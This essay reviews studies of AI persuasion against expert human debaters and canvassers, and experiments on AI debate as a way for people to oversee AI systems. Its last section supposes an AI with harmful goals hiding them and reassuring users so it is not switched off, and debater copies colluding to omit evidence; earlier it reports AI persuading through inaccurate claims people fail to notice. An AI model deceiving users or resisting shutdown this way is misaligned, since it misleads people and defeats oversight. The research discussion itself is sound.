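*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with a total of 18,978 conversations. In the first three, the AI or a human tried to change a participant's attitude, measured on a scale from 0 to 100, on one of ten issues. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

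The human persuaders included debaters from world championships, who could choose their issues, research them beforehand and win £1,000 bonuses. Across the first two experiments, the AI systems moved attitudes by 13.9 points compared with the control group. They beat the debaters by 6.0 points, and by 4.1 points after the debaters had practised against the AI and seen what it would have said at key moments. In the third experiment, the AI systems beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. The canvassers had typically had about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

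The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. People also enjoyed the limited conversations less and felt less understood, so the smaller number of claims may not be the only reason the AI became less persuasive.

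This seems to conflict with *Just the Facts*, where halving the length of the replies did no detectable harm. But the shorter replies still contained about 18 claims per conversation, compared with 26 in the standard version. If the same proportional cut in claims had the same effect as in the experiments with debaters, the loss would have been only about 1.5 points, far too small for Costello and colleagues to detect.

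The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI or a canvasser. The AI, instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control group. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased it by 7 pence.

Most of the change in attitudes had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the original conversation. The effects of the conspiracy dialogues seem to last longer, but they were tracked for only two months, and people may hold on to a new fact about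 an old event longer than a new opinion about a policy.

People may also be harder to persuade outside a paid study. In Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, the psychologist Tom Stafford points out that these conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, which may be much more sincere attention than most people give to opposing views in daily life.

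### More claims, true or false

Stafford considers it good news that facts persuade people, because this limits persuaders to what they can reasonably claim about the world. But this limit is not reassuring, because listeners do not reliably notice when the facts are wrong.

Across 13 groups of conversations, the total number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People whose partner made a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think that the partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Hackenburg and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Costello and others, which found that AI systems can convince people of conspiracy theories. A chatbot that invents evidence may therefore gain much of the advantage that Stafford attributes to facts.

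*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the study with nearly 77,000 participants mentioned earlier, points to the same conclusion. It tested 19 language models on 707 political issues and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. In Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg says that the techniques that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

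*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that talking to an AI reduced people's false beliefs but did not give them a lasting ability to tell true claims from false ones.

### One adviser or two debaters

If a listener cannot tell when an AI system is wrong, a second system could point out its mistakes. AI safety researchers proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a human judge decides between them. The researchers hoped that exposing a false claim would be easier than defending it.

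Experiments usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that is right half the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), human judges using debate answered difficult reading-comprehension questions with up to 88% accuracy. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) used weaker AI models as judges. Debate beat consultancy in both studies, but in the second it beat letting the judge answer alone only on some tasks.

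*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people are more likely to have strong opinions than on a reading-comprehension passage. The study used 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. One was that homemade cloth masks block fewer bacteria and viruses than surgical ones. The 68 judges were Americans, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones.

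Each judge first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. They then went through three rounds with one adviser or two debaters, all running on GPT-4o, and could ask questions before answering again. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges | Correct before debate | After debate | Correct before one adviser | After one adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64% | 71% | 63% | 56% |
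| Sceptical views | 62% | 69% | 59% | 64% |
| All | 63% | 70% | 61% | 60% |

Judges changed their answer in 164 sessions with the single adviser, but their answers did not improve overall, since 79 changes were to the right answer and 85 to the wrong one. In debate sessions, judges changed fewer answers (117), but 74 of those changes were to the right answer.

The adviser's effect was about equally strong in both directions. The share of correct answers rose from 62% to 84% when the adviser argued for the truth, and fell from 61% to 37% when it argued for a falsehood.

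Debate's advantage therefore depends on how unreliable the adviser is. If judges had responded the same way to an adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time, they would have done better with it than with the debate. A person who asks a generally accurate chatbot about a settled fact may gain little from hearing a second chatbot argue the opposite. The case for debate is strongest when nobody knows how reliable the adviser is.

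Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic, but they were still not good judges. Their average squared error was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after hearing one adviser. Always answering "50%" would score 0.25, which is better than the judges who heard one adviser and only slightly worse than those who heard a debate.

The benefit for sceptical judges is less certain. They did only about five points better with debate than with the adviser, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The study had many sessions but only 68 people, so an unusual judge could affect several results. Rahman and colleagues also tested climate claims, but only with AI models as judges, so those results are little evidence of how people would respond.

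### From checked facts to AI risk

A simple search of preprints found no experiment that measured people's credence in an AI risk claim before and after they discussed it with a chatbot. Kestin and Soares similarly observe that researchers have done comparatively little work on how structured arguments change any audience's views about existential risk from AI. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative chatbot conversations with 1,035 people, included a belief about AI, but it was that AI can provide emotional support.

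A conversation with an AI system could probably change people's stated credence in AI catastrophe, at least for a while, since similar conversations have changed views on many other subjects. The debate experiments don't show whether it would also make those people more accurate, because the experiments used only questions that experts can settle.

Some claims in the AI risk debate are like the COVID-19 claims. Two AI debaters could help a listener learn what happened in a safety test or what a survey asked researchers, because one of them could point to the original report. But a listener who gets these facts right still has to decide whether future systems would seek power and whether people could stop them. No document contains the answers to those questions, so an honest debater may have no decisive way to expose a bad argument about them.

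A two-sided debate also suits a true-or-false question better than a probability. Suppose a listener begins with a 5% credence in catastrophe and finds the two sides' arguments equally strong. The likelihood ratios cancel, so the credence should stay at 5%. But the format presents catastrophe and survival as equal options, which could draw the listener towards 50%, as partition dependence does in surveys. Judges of COVID-19 claims had less reason to worry about this, because every claim was either true or false.

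### When an AI system argues about AI

An AI system may have a stake in what people conclude about AI risk. Instrumental convergence suggests that a system with harmful goals would have a reason to hide them, since people are less likely to switch off a system they think is safe. If a safe system and a dangerous one would each reassure users 90% of the time, the reassurance has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it is no evidence of which system a user is talking to.

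Listeners should give little weight to which side an AI system takes, and judge its reasons as they would judge the same reasons in an unsigned article. This applies even to warnings, which might seem more credible coming from an AI system because they go against its interest. A language model may produce warnings simply because its training text contains many of them or because its developer trained it to sound cautious. The developer could also profit from customers who think its products are safe or from investors who think they are immensely powerful.

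Debate removes part of this problem, since one of the systems has to argue that AI is dangerous. It works less well if both debaters are copies of one model, as they were in the COVID-19 experiment. Copies could share blind spots, and if the model had harmful goals, both could leave out the same damaging evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI companies could also bias arguments by deciding which positions their models will defend. Organisers could reduce these risks by using models from competing companies and letting a human critic question both.

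Researchers could test these formats by randomly assigning people to talk to an AI system that argues for an AI risk claim, talk to one that argues against it, hear the two debate, or discuss an unrelated topic. Another group could read a transcript of someone else's conversation, which would give them the same kind of information without answers to their own objections. Comparing them with the people who talked to an AI system would show how much those answers matter. To test whether people notice bad evidence, the researchers could include a few false statements about published safety tests and correct them at the end. They could also tell half of each group that the arguments came from a human expert. This label made little difference in a study of conspiracy beliefs that *Just the Facts* cites, but it might matter more when the argument is about whether to trust AI.
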